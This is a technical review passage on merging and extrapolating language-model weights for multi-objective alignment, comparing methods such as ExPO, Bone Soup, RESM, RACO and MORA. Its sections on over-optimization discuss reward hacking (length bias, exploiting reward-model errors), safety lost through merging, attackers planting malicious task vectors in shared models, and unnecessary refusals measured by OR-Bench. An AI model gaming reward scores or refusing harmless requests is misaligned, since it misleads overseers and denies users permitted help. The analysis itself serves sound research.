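An extrapolated mixture lies beyond the models a developer has trained and tested, so those models' scores are weaker evidence of how it will behave. Extrapolation can go too far, amplify unwanted changes, or follow the difference between two models that have no useful relation. A mixture can also do very well on the scores used to choose it and still be worse than its source models.

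### When the linear approximation runs out

Extrapolation relies on a model's outputs changing almost linearly with its parameters. *LAMP* (2025), which generates three-dimensional shapes by mixing network parameters, works out the error in this approximation. Write the output of source model i as f(θi) = f(θ0) + g·Δi + R(θi), where g is the gradient at the reference model and R(θi) is the part that the linear terms miss. For mixing coefficients ci that sum to one, the linear terms cancel, which leaves

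f(Σ ciθi) − Σ cif(θi) = R(Σ ciθi) − Σ ciR(θi).

In a smooth network, the remainder R grows roughly with the square of the distance from the reference model. A convex mixture is never farther from the reference model than its farthest source model, so the error stays small if the source models are close. With coefficients of 2 and −1, the mixture can be three times as far from the reference model as either source model is, and its remainder about nine times as large.

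On the line between two models, the error at position t is approximately h × t(t − 1)/2, where h is the second derivative of the output along the line. The size of the error is h/8 at the midpoint, 3h/8 at t = 1.5 and h at t = 2. The earlier one-parameter model, which outputs the square of its parameter, shows the same growth. With endpoints at 1.0 and 1.2, the error at the midpoint was 0.01. At t = 2, the parameter is 1.4 and the output is 1.96, which is 0.08 more than the 1.88 that a straight line predicts.

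The error of the linear prediction also changes sign at the endpoints. If a score is concave in the mixing weight, mixtures between the two models score above the straight line through the models' scores, and mixtures beyond them score below it. Extrapolation therefore gains less than the line predicts because of the same curvature that makes averaging work. This fits the ExPO results, in which the gains always fell short of the linear prediction.

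In an early test of how far the line can be extended, Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues (2023), in *Mode Combinability*, trained two copies of a small image classifier from different random starting points. They reordered the internal units of one copy to match the other, then moved along the line from t = −1 to t = 2. Loss and accuracy on the training images were virtually unchanged up to 0.25 beyond either endpoint. On new images, performance began to decline slowly as soon as t left the segment between the two copies, and it declined much faster without the reordering. Both copies had learned the same task from the same images, so the experiment measured how far the region of good models extends, not whether extrapolation can improve a model.

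Gemma-3-12B shows what happens farther out. Hu and colleagues extended the line from the base model (t = 0) past the instruction-tuned version (t = 1):

| t | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8 | 55.8 | 0.53 |
| 1.2 | 36.7 | 52.8 | 0.57 |
| 1.4 | 32.5 | 42.2 | 0.59 |
| 1.6 | 26.0 | 21.4 | 0.62 |
| 1.8 | 17.8 | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

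The mathematics score falls by 3 points over the first step of 0.2, 11 over the second and 21 over the third, as expected if the error grows faster than the distance. At t = 2, the model does little better on MMLU-Pro than guessing among ten options.

Scores inside the segment did little to predict this. A parabola through the mathematics scores at t = 0, 0.5 and 1 peaks at t = 1.18, but the actual score had already fallen to 55.1 at t = 1.1. The instruction-following score rose almost linearly across the same three points, which suggests further gains, but it also fell at t = 1.1. Developers therefore have to test the extrapolated models directly. Short periods of training between extrapolations also help, as they did in reinforcement learning.

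### Directions that carry unwanted features

A task vector contains everything that training changed, including changes the developer didn't want, and ExPO with α = 8 multiplies all of it by nine. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the ExPO paper, examines answer length as one such unwanted feature in detail. In its preference data, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. A model can therefore lower its training loss partly by writing more, even when the extra text adds nothing.

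In ExPO's shortened training runs, extrapolation raised the reward score on held-out instructions from 3.13 to 4.79 for the model trained on 5 percent of the data, and from 3.59 to 5.82 for the model trained on 10 percent. The best score, 6.08, came from the model trained on 20 percent. With 40 percent, even a very small α made the answers much longer, but the reward did not keep rising with length. The highest rewards typically came with answers of moderate length, about 500 to 600 tokens.

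Win rates against GPT-4 point the same way. The table compares ExPO's gains in the raw and length-controlled win rates:

| Share of preference data | Gain in raw win rate | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 12.0 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 2.8 |

For the model trained on 40 percent of the data, the length correction removes almost two thirds of the gain. It removes little of the fully trained model's gain, so more data does not always mean a stronger length bias. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers chose a separate α for each model.

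Training harder on the same data had a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues kept the 20 percent share and raised either the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. The resulting models had somewhat higher rewards before extrapolation, but their best rewards after it were lower than with the default settings. Even small values of α made them long-winded without a noticeable gain in reward. The researchers attribute this to the models overfitting to the shortcut in the data, which made the task vector point partly toward length instead of quality.

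One remedy is to stop training early. Recording answer length during the search for α also takes almost no extra work. Another remedy is to choose source models whose unwanted features cancel. If two runs lengthen answers by the same amount, the difference between their parameters should contain little of that change. The code study used such a pair, trained with loose and strict tests.

Extrapolating only part of the network may also be possible. In the code study, the other Zheng group swapped layers between the two models, and swapping the middle half reproduced the full change in behavior. The parameter differences were spread almost evenly across most layers, so their size did not show which layers mattered. The researchers suggest limiting future training to part of the network to get a direction with fewer side effects.

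### Models that are not suitably related

Zheng and colleagues also tried ExPO on four kinds of pairs other than a supervised model and its preference-trained version, with α between 0.1 and 0.5, and scored the results with the same reward model. None of them benefited:

| Pair | Models | Effect of extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its supervised version | Mistral-7B v0.1 and its Instruct version | Performance declined |
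| Supervised models from different base models | Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1 and v0.2 | Models easily collapsed |
| Supervised models from the same base model | OpenChat-3.5 and its 0106 update | No benefit |
| RLHF models from the same base model | Gemma-7B-it and its 1.1 update | No benefit |

Extrapolating from a base model through its supervised version can fail because supervised training does not directly optimize human preference, so the step between the two models need not point toward answers that people prefer. The Gemma-3 results are consistent with this, since that extrapolation also starts at a base model. Extrapolating between models fine-tuned from different base models can fail because they lack linear mode connectivity, so the line between them may not pass through working models.

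For the last two pairs, the researchers speculate that the score peaks somewhere between the models. Neither model started from the other, so no training run raised the score along the line between them. Suppose the score is −(t − 0.8)², with the older model at t = 0 and the newer one at t = 1. The older model then scores −0.64 and the newer one −0.04, but extrapolating to t = 1.1 lowers the score to −0.09. So an improvement from one release to the next is not enough to justify extrapolation. Scoring a few mixtures of the two models would be an easy way to test whether the peak lies between them. The Gemma pair is also hard to interpret because Google has not disclosed whether both versions began from the same supervised checkpoint.

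Extrapolation can fail even when both models are fine-tuned from the same starting model. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) generate difficult traffic situations for testing self-driving cars. They fine-tuned two copies of a model that predicts how vehicles move, one with a weight of 0.9 on aggressive driving and 0.1 on realism, and the other with these weights reversed. Extending the line beyond the two fine-tuned models produced unstable models whose preference rewards dropped sharply. Adding multiples of the task vectors instead was much more stable and pushed the driving further in the chosen direction.

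Writing out the coefficients shows how the methods differ. Going half a length past the aggressive model on the direct line gives

θ0 + 1.5Δaggressive − 0.5Δrealistic.

Adding half of the aggressive task vector to the aggressive model gives θ0 + 1.5Δaggressive. Extrapolating along the direct line from the realism model through the aggressive model exaggerates aggression equally but also subtracts part of the realism training, which probably removes some of what keeps the vehicle's path plausible. The length of the step is a less likely cause of implausible paths. The angle between the two task vectors was below 90 degrees, so if they were equally long, a step along the direct line was at most 1.4 times as long as the corresponding step along one task vector.

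The code study also extended the direct line between two source models, but the solve rate stayed nearly flat for half the line's length beyond either end. Zheng and colleagues argue that such a line is meaningful only if the models share a starting point, differ along one interpretable axis and are otherwise trained identically. The driving models largely meet these conditions too, so the conditions cannot be sufficient.

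The relation between the rewards may explain the difference. A program that passes every test also passes the short ones, so the strict and loose rewards agree about the best programs. Both code models probably learned much the same skills, which cancel when one model is subtracted from the other. The two driving rewards, by contrast, favor nearly opposite behavior, and subtracting one model removes something the other depends on. The code models may also have been closer to each other than the driving models were, but no published comparison of the distances settles this.

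The results look stable partly because of what was measured. The solve rate stayed flat because a drop in slow programs offset a rise in incorrect ones, while the driving study tracked rewards that each model had been trained to increase. Stability also depended on model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, unusable output became the main problem once the mixture was more than one full length beyond the loosely trained model.

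### Over-optimization through the choice of coefficients

Choosing coefficients is a form of optimization, even though it involves no gradient descent. If the score used to choose them is imperfect, the search can exploit the score's errors, just as training can.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the general mechanism in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A reward model compresses many human concerns into one number. At first, higher scores go with better answers. Strong optimization then moves a model toward kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length, formatting or a deferential tone can dominate the score. Their survey concerns training, but the argument applies to any search for high scores. Extrapolation increases the risk because it produces models unlike those whose answers the reward model was trained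 on. Extrapolating output probabilities is also equivalent to weakening the KL penalty.

If the reward model is biased, extrapolating even slightly beyond the trained model can reduce quality. Suppose the true quality along a line is t − t²/2, which peaks at the trained model, t = 1, and the reward model adds 0.3t because it favors longer answers. Quality and score both rise up to t = 1, so a search restricted to convex mixtures correctly chooses t = 1 despite this bias. But the score peaks at t = 1.3, so a search that allows extrapolation raises the score from 0.80 to 0.845 while lowering the true quality from 0.50 to 0.455.

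Chance errors are a separate problem because they make the best-scoring mixture look better than it is. Suppose all candidates are equally good and their measured scores contain independent random errors of the same size. The best of five will then appear about 1.2 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of 252, the number in PEO's search, about 2.8. Neighboring mixtures tend to share errors, so the real bias is smaller. Scoring the chosen mixture on new prompts removes this bias but not a reward model's systematic mistakes, so PEO's gains remain in doubt.

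### Behavior that no objective measured

A mixture can improve on every chosen objective while its refusals, honesty or calibration change unnoticed. In the ToxiGen safety scores that Hu and colleagues report for Gemma-3-12B, the midpoint was hardly safer than the base model, and about two thirds of the gain came in the last tenth of the line. Because safety can change this abruptly, it can't be reliably inferred from the scores of nearby models on the line. The tests beyond t = 1 covered accuracy, instruction following and calibration but not safety, so it is unknown whether ToxiGen scores hold up there.

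Calibration kept getting worse beyond the instruction-tuned model. At t = 2, the model answered about 12 percent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.67. If overconfidence accounts for all of that error, the model's average confidence was about 79 percent, which accuracy alone would not show.

Small steps look better on broad capability tests. Zheng and colleagues found that, for the twelve released models taken together, ExPO slightly raised the average score across six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. But an average can hide offsetting changes, such as the higher truthfulness and lower mathematics scores in the shortened training runs.

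Merging can improve or reduce safety. Song and Zheng describe merging parameters to restore safety lost during later fine-tuning. Subtracting a task vector can also suppress unwanted behavior, but only if it is the right vector, because subtracting an alignment vector can weaken safeguards. In its review of earlier work, *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can reduce an aligned model's safety even when the training data is harmless. Merging in a mathematics or code model may therefore unintentionally reduce safety, and a coefficient above one would enlarge the loss.

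A source model downloaded from someone else may also contain a malicious task vector, which an attacker plants in a model that others are likely to merge. The same review describes research on these attacks. Developers can rule them out more easily if they trained every source model themselves.

### Safeguards for choosing coefficients

The simplest precaution is to limit the coefficients. MVA caps each one at 1, and ExPO's search on released models stopped at α = 0.5. But no single limit suits every case. The best α for a briefly trained model was 8, while Gemma-3-12B had already lost accuracy at t = 1.1. Much of this difference is probably due to the size of the task vector. Preference training usually changes the parameters little, and a short run changes them even less, so a large multiple of that change can still be a small step. ExPO's theory requires α × Δ to be small compared with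 the parameters. Limiting the distance moved would follow that condition more closely than limiting α, although measuring distance would not show whether the direction is sound.

Pareto filtering on held-out data offers little protection against over-optimization, because a mixture that exploits the reward model scores well and passes the filter. Adding a safety score as another objective does not solve this. A mixture already on the Pareto front stays there, however unsafe it is, because no other mixture matches it on all the original objectives. A developer who cares about refusals should instead set a minimum refusal rate and discard every mixture below it before filtering the rest.

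The final test should also use separate data from the search. Zheng and colleagues checked how much this matters in the code study, where they chose groups of five mixtures to share a fixed number of attempts at each problem. They selected the groups on one set of hard problems and tested them on a newer set. The groups beat the best single model only when the number of attempts and the number of allowed submissions were large enough. Groups selected directly on the newer problems did better still, so some of a chosen mixture's apparent advantage disappears on new problems.

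An independent judge can catch errors that new prompts cannot. For the twelve released models, Zheng and colleagues chose α with a reward model that was not used to train any of them, then judged the answers with GPT-4 models. They also checked whether the 1,000 held-out examples used to choose α gave ExPO an unfair advantage in the controlled runs. The ordinary models still performed much worse than the extrapolated ones after further training on those examples.

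However, reward models and GPT-4 can share biases, such as a tendency to favor long answers. The length-controlled win rate reduces this problem, and its ranking of models correlates at 0.98 with one based on human votes. But that correlation comes from ordinary models, and extrapolated models may write in ways that few of those do, so people should still read a sample of the extrapolated models' answers.

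Tests of unmeasured behavior should compare the mixture with the reference model and every source model on refusals, truthfulness, calibration and answer length. A fixed list of harmful requests is not enough to test safety. *When Skills Meet Safety* points out that most work on safe merging relies on such static tests, which systematically overstate how well a model resists attack. A stronger test lets the attacker adapt to the mixture, but the developer has to repeat it whenever the coefficients change, which makes it less convenient to choose a new balance without retraining.

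## Comparing the frontiers that the methods reach

Most papers compare a new method with only one or two others, on their own choice of models and rewards. Xie and colleagues compared Bone Soup with three others on Llama-2 7B, using the same reward models and the same 11 preference settings for all four. Bone Soup, rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding all combine source models. The fourth method, Rewards-in-Context, trains a single model on answers labeled with their reward scores, and the user then writes the desired scores into the prompt.

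Each cell of the table gives the hypervolume, where higher is better, followed by a controllability score.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 1.06, 0.84 | 1.12, 1.00 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 1.08, 1.00 | 1.09, 1.00 | 0.62, 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45, 0.85 | 0.66, 0.80 | 1.23, 0.82 |
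| Bone Soup | 1.24, 1.00 | 1.24, 1.00 | 1.12, 1.00 |

On helpfulness and harmlessness, Bone Soup's hypervolume was 17 percent above the rewarded soup's. Multi-objective decoding was about level with rewarded soups on all three tasks, although it runs two networks for every token. Rewards-in-Context did very badly on the assistant tasks but had the largest hypervolume on summaries. Its 11 settings produced only six models on the summary front, while every setting of the three mixing methods produced a model on that front.

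The controllability score is the share of pairs of settings (55 pairs here) in which the rewards are in the same order as the preference weights on every objective. For example, if a user moves weight from harmlessness to helpfulness, the helpfulness reward should rise and the harmlessness reward should fall.

The rewarded soup's score of 0.84 means that about nine pairs failed. This is odd because the paper also counts all 11 soup models on the front, where no model dominates another. A pair of such models can fail only if both rewards move the wrong way. Either the soup gave users the opposite of what they asked for in about nine cases, or one of the two figures is wrong.

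A perfect score does not guarantee useful control, because the score does not measure the size of each change. For example, 11 nearly identical models could still score 1.00 if their rewards were in the right order. The score also does not measure quality, so it needs to be read alongside the hypervolume.

Bone Soup's lead may come partly from the final extrapolation away from the reference model. The reward models used in training also scored the results. The harmlessness and helpfulness models matched human judgments on only 74 and 73 percent of held-out comparisons, which leaves considerable room for over-optimization.

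### Mixing data instead of models

A developer who wants one balanced model can put all the preference data into a single training run. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with model merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by what the labels measure. They trained one model per group with DPO for merging, and one model on a blend of all ten datasets for data mixing.

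The table shows each method's average relative gain over the starting model, in percent, with the three qualities counting equally.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixing, proportions set by rules of thumb | 3.85 | 0.18 |
| Data mixing, examples chosen by a reward model | 7.68 | 1.21 |
| Data mixing, conflicting examples filtered out | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Plain average of the source models | 7.39 | 0.04 |
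| Rewarded soup | 9.60 | −0.16 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 3.36 |

The best data mixture beat the rewarded soup on both models, though only narrowly on Llama. RESM, the paper's own merging method, outperformed both. It splits each task vector into its main directions, makes the directions from different models orthogonal, and rescales them before adding them to the reference model. This is not an affine mixture with one coefficient per model, so we can infer little about simple mixing from its success. RESM also produces one model, with no setting for a user to adjust.

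RESM's lead depends heavily on how Yang and colleagues measure harmlessness. They average SaladBench, a safety test, with OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. The original Llama model scored only 27 on OR-Bench. RESM raised this to 69, while the SaladBench score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9. Harmlessness accounts for more than three quarters of RESM's average gain on Llama, so most of that gain reflects fewer unnecessary refusals.

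### Putting the preference in the prompt

Controlling a model through its prompt may still work well, although Rewards-in-Context, which takes this approach, looks weak in the Bone Soup comparison. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces another method of this kind. Each training step draws random preference weights and puts them at the start of the prompt. The model generates two answers, and a reward model for each objective scores them. The answer with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO update. After training, a user sets the balance between objectives by changing the weights in the prompt.

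Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, with one pair of rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness and another for the quality and factual consistency of summaries. They included two merging baselines: rewarded soups trained with reinforcement learning, and soups whose source models were each trained with online DPO on one reward. Total training was about equal, since the two source models each received one pass through the data and the prompt-controlled model received two.

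The prompt-controlled model's front dominated the rewarded soups' front in all four tests. It did not dominate the front of the online DPO soups, which reached the highest score on each individual reward. The prompt-controlled model did better between those extremes, and Gupta and colleagues attribute this to each source model doing poorly on the reward it was not trained on. Changing only how the source models were trained made the soup much more competitive, so part of the prompt-controlled model's lead over rewarded soups must come from the training algorithm.

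Prompt control can also fail when the random preference weights are drawn from a poorly chosen distribution. When the weights were mostly near zero or one, the assistant learned to be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. When they were mostly near one half, the summarization model wrote much the same summaries whatever the prompt asked for. The best distribution differed between the two tasks, so a developer has to tune it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in a prompt can guide the outcome but do not guarantee it.

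Rewards-in-Context was competitive in these experiments, although it soon stopped improving with further training. Its poor result on Llama-2 may therefore be partly due to how it was trained there.

### Correcting conflicts during training

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, which goes back to a separate training run for each balance of objectives and is designed to handle conflicts better within each run. It needs no reward models because it applies the DPO loss to each objective's own preference labels.

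Ordinary weighted training sums the objectives' gradients, weighted by preference. If the gradients conflict, a step along this sum can improve one objective while worsening another. RACO adds a correction that favors the objective the step would otherwise help least. The correction points along p1g1 + p2g2, where g1 and g2 are the two objectives' gradients and RACO recalculates the weights p1 and p2 at every step.

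Without a limit, this correction can give the less important objective more influence than the user wants. RACO therefore caps each p at the corresponding preference weight. Suppose the preference weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the program calculates p1 = 0.3 and p2 = 0.7. The cap reduces p2 to 0.2 and leaves p1 at 0.3, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70 to 40 percent. In the ablations, the cap helped most when the preference weights were very unequal.

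The experiments used Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with four to eight billion parameters. On summaries, RACO reached a better front than weighted DPO and AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. On helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the two baselines. Depending on the model and the baseline, RACO won between 53 and 77 percent of the comparisons with a helpfulness weight of 0.8, and between 47 and 71 percent with equal weights.

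Chen and colleagues did not include a merging baseline, so how RACO compares with merging is unknown. They restricted the comparison to methods that train on fixed data and produce a front, but a soup of two DPO models would meet both conditions. RACO also needs a new training run for each balance of objectives, so the five preference settings in its fronts took five runs, whereas a soup would take two.

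### The case against merging

Gupta and colleagues object that merged models are expensive to serve because each balance needs its own parameters. The expense grows with more objectives and finer settings, while a prompt-controlled model serves everyone with the same parameters. The objection matters little for a developer who offers a few fixed balances and can prepare each mixture in advance.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that merging, data selection and balancing algorithms all reach only compromises along a fixed frontier, and that the training prompts keep it fixed. When their model answered prompts from a safety dataset, more than 30 percent of its answers received the lowest helpfulness score. Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 did not raise the scores.

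MORA uses a language model to combine a safety prompt with a second request that calls for a different quality, so that a standard refusal is no longer a good answer. The model being trained then answers several versions of the new prompt. For DPO, MORA uses the most helpful safe answer as the preferred response and the least helpful unsafe answer as the rejected one.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on a Llama-3 model, using data on safety and general helpfulness. They measured harmlessness as the percentage of harmless answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness as a win rate on AlpacaEval.

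| Method | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| Soup of DPO models | 60.4 | 67.3 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 67.3 | 68.3 |
| Multi-objective online DPO | 95.0 | 69.1 |
| MORA | 96.5 | 79.1 |

Online DPO and MORA score far higher on harmlessness than the other methods, and both train on answers sampled from the model itself. The DPO soup and the model trained on mixed data both learned from existing answers, and their averages of the two scores are within half a point of each other. The training data may therefore explain more of the large gap in harmlessness than merging does. MORA also replaced the ordinary safety prompts with 5,856 new ones, so it had information that the other methods lacked. A fairer test of merging would train source models on MORA's data and then average them.

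The table also gives only one point for the soup, although a soup can produce a range of balances between objectives. In a second test that added truthfulness, more elaborate merging methods did much better than the plain soup. With the HelpSteer2 data, the model merged with KnOTS answered 87 percent of the AdvBench requests harmlessly, compared with 57 percent for the soup. Its helpfulness score was slightly lower, at 59.6 compared with 61.2.

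Huang and colleagues are right that averaging cannot supply good answers that no source model has learned to give. Their sampling experiment is weaker evidence that the prompts set the limit, because it shows what one model tends to write, and a better model might find a safe and useful answer to the same prompt. Extrapolation can also improve on the front that averaging reaches, as PEO and MVA did by their own scores.

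### Why the papers' scores do not form one ranking

These results are not directly comparable because the papers measure different things. Xie and colleagues report an area of 1.24 for Bone Soup, defined by reward scores, while Yang and colleagues report a relative gain of 14.97 percent on benchmarks for RESM. For some of their fronts, Chen and colleagues measure how strongly a model favors the preferred one of two existing summaries, rather than scoring generated answers.

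Hypervolumes from different papers may not be comparable either, because papers use different conventions, reference points and reward scales. Results can differ even between papers from the same research group. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Bone Soup's hypervolume is 15 percent above that of multi-objective decoding in the original paper, but the percentages in the group's *Merge and Guide* imply a lead of only about 10 percent.

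Relative gains depend on a model's starting score. Raising OR-Bench from 27 to 54 doubles the score, but Mistral began at 75 and could not have doubled its score. This helps explain why nearly every method in the data-mixing study looks better on Llama.

The methods also differ in how much they search. Bone Soup chooses among three reward mixes and five extrapolation strengths, PEO searched hundreds of coefficient combinations, and a rewarded soup may use the preference weights without any search. Ranking the methods therefore requires rerunning them with the same starting model, rewards, test prompts and search budget.

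### What each method costs

The resources needed to train and run each method are easier to compare, because they follow from how the method works. The table assumes N objectives and leaves out the search for coefficients.

| Method | Training runs | Networks to run per token | Reachable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalarized training, data mixing or RACO | One per balance | 1 | Only the balances trained |
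| Rewarded soup | N | 1 | Convex hull of the source models |
| Bone Soup | N, plus short runs to choose the reward mix | 1 | Affine combinations of the source models, then extrapolation from the reference model |
| PEO or MVA | N | 1 | Affine combinations that include the reference model |
| Multi-objective decoding | N | N, or N + 1 with the reference model | Weighted products of output probabilities |
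| Merge and Guide | About 2N | 2 or 3 with merged value models | A Bone Soup mixture adjusted token by token |
| Rewards-in-Context or multi-objective online DPO | 1, in several stages for Rewards-in-Context | 1 | Balances the model has learned to follow from the prompt |

The prompt-controlled model in the PaLM 2 experiments needed only one training run, but that run was twice as long as each source model's, so it saved no training with two objectives. It might save training with more objectives, but Gupta and colleagues tested only two. Many affine combinations are unusable, so a larger reachable region is not always an advantage.

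Lambert describes how merging has reached commercial models such as Cohere's Command A. In this use, the developer chooses the mixture once and releases a single model, rather than letting each user choose a balance. Cohere's use of merging also does not show that it was trading helpfulness against harmlessness. Developers who train a student model to imitate their specialists also can no longer change the balance by arithmetic.

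### How much of the conflict is real?

If the conflict between objectives comes mainly from poor data or training, better source models could achieve more than better mixing. Evidence from reward models suggests that part of the conflict arises when one network has to learn both objectives. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. Of the test cases that at least one of the single-objective models judged correctly, the model trained for both judged only 57 percent correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62 percent on harmlessness tasks.

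The researchers also looked for neurons that were especially active for each objective. Nearly half of the neurons they found for helpfulness and harmlessness were the same. They copied the activity of these shared neurons from the single-objective models into the combined one. Activity from the helpful model and activity from the harmless model pushed the combined model's judgments in opposite directions.

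The retention figures probably overstate how much ability was lost. On an easy set of ordinary instructions, the helpful model chose the better answer 87 percent of the time and the harmless model 18 percent. On a set where the wrong answer looks more polished, the scores were 23 and 74 percent. Scores so far below 50 percent suggest that each model had a crude bias, such as favoring or avoiding elaborate answers. Two models with opposite biases will together get most cases right, but no single model could keep both biases. The results still support giving each objective its own reward model, as rewarded soups and multi-objective online DPO do.

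Conflicting labels can also be useful. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies which comparisons to label when labels are expensive. Its method estimates how much each label would change the model and selects the non-redundant labels with the largest expected effect. Without any instruction to look for conflicts, the method often chose pairs on which the objectives disagreed, including 50 to 60 percent of the pairs it chose from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

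The model should learn more from new labels when the objectives disagree. Suppose the helpfulness label has a 90 percent chance of favoring the first answer and the harmlessness label has only a 20 percent chance. Any probability the model gives to the first answer must differ from one of these figures by at least 35 percentage points, so the model should learn something from at least one of the two labels. When the objectives agree, the model can match both, and further labels then add little.

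When the researchers excluded conflicting pairs and used the same budget for other pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the result may not hold for human judgments.

This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose best data mixture filtered out conflicts. The training methods may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues pooled all their data under one loss, with nothing to show which objective each label serves, so conflicting labels look like noise. Vu and colleagues kept a separate loss for each objective and combined the gradients with RACO's rule, so a disagreement between objectives can be informative.

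The starting model also affects how much helpfulness and safety conflict. Huang and colleagues started from a model with no preference training. Training it on helpfulness alone lowered its harmlessness from 47 to 30 percent, and training it on safety alone lowered its helpfulness win rate from 50 to 36 percent. Yang and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3 that already refused too often. Helpfulness training raised its OR-Bench score from 27 to 42, while its SaladBench score fell by only 1.3 points. Much of the apparent conflict in that model came from unnecessary refusals, which training could remove with little loss of safety.
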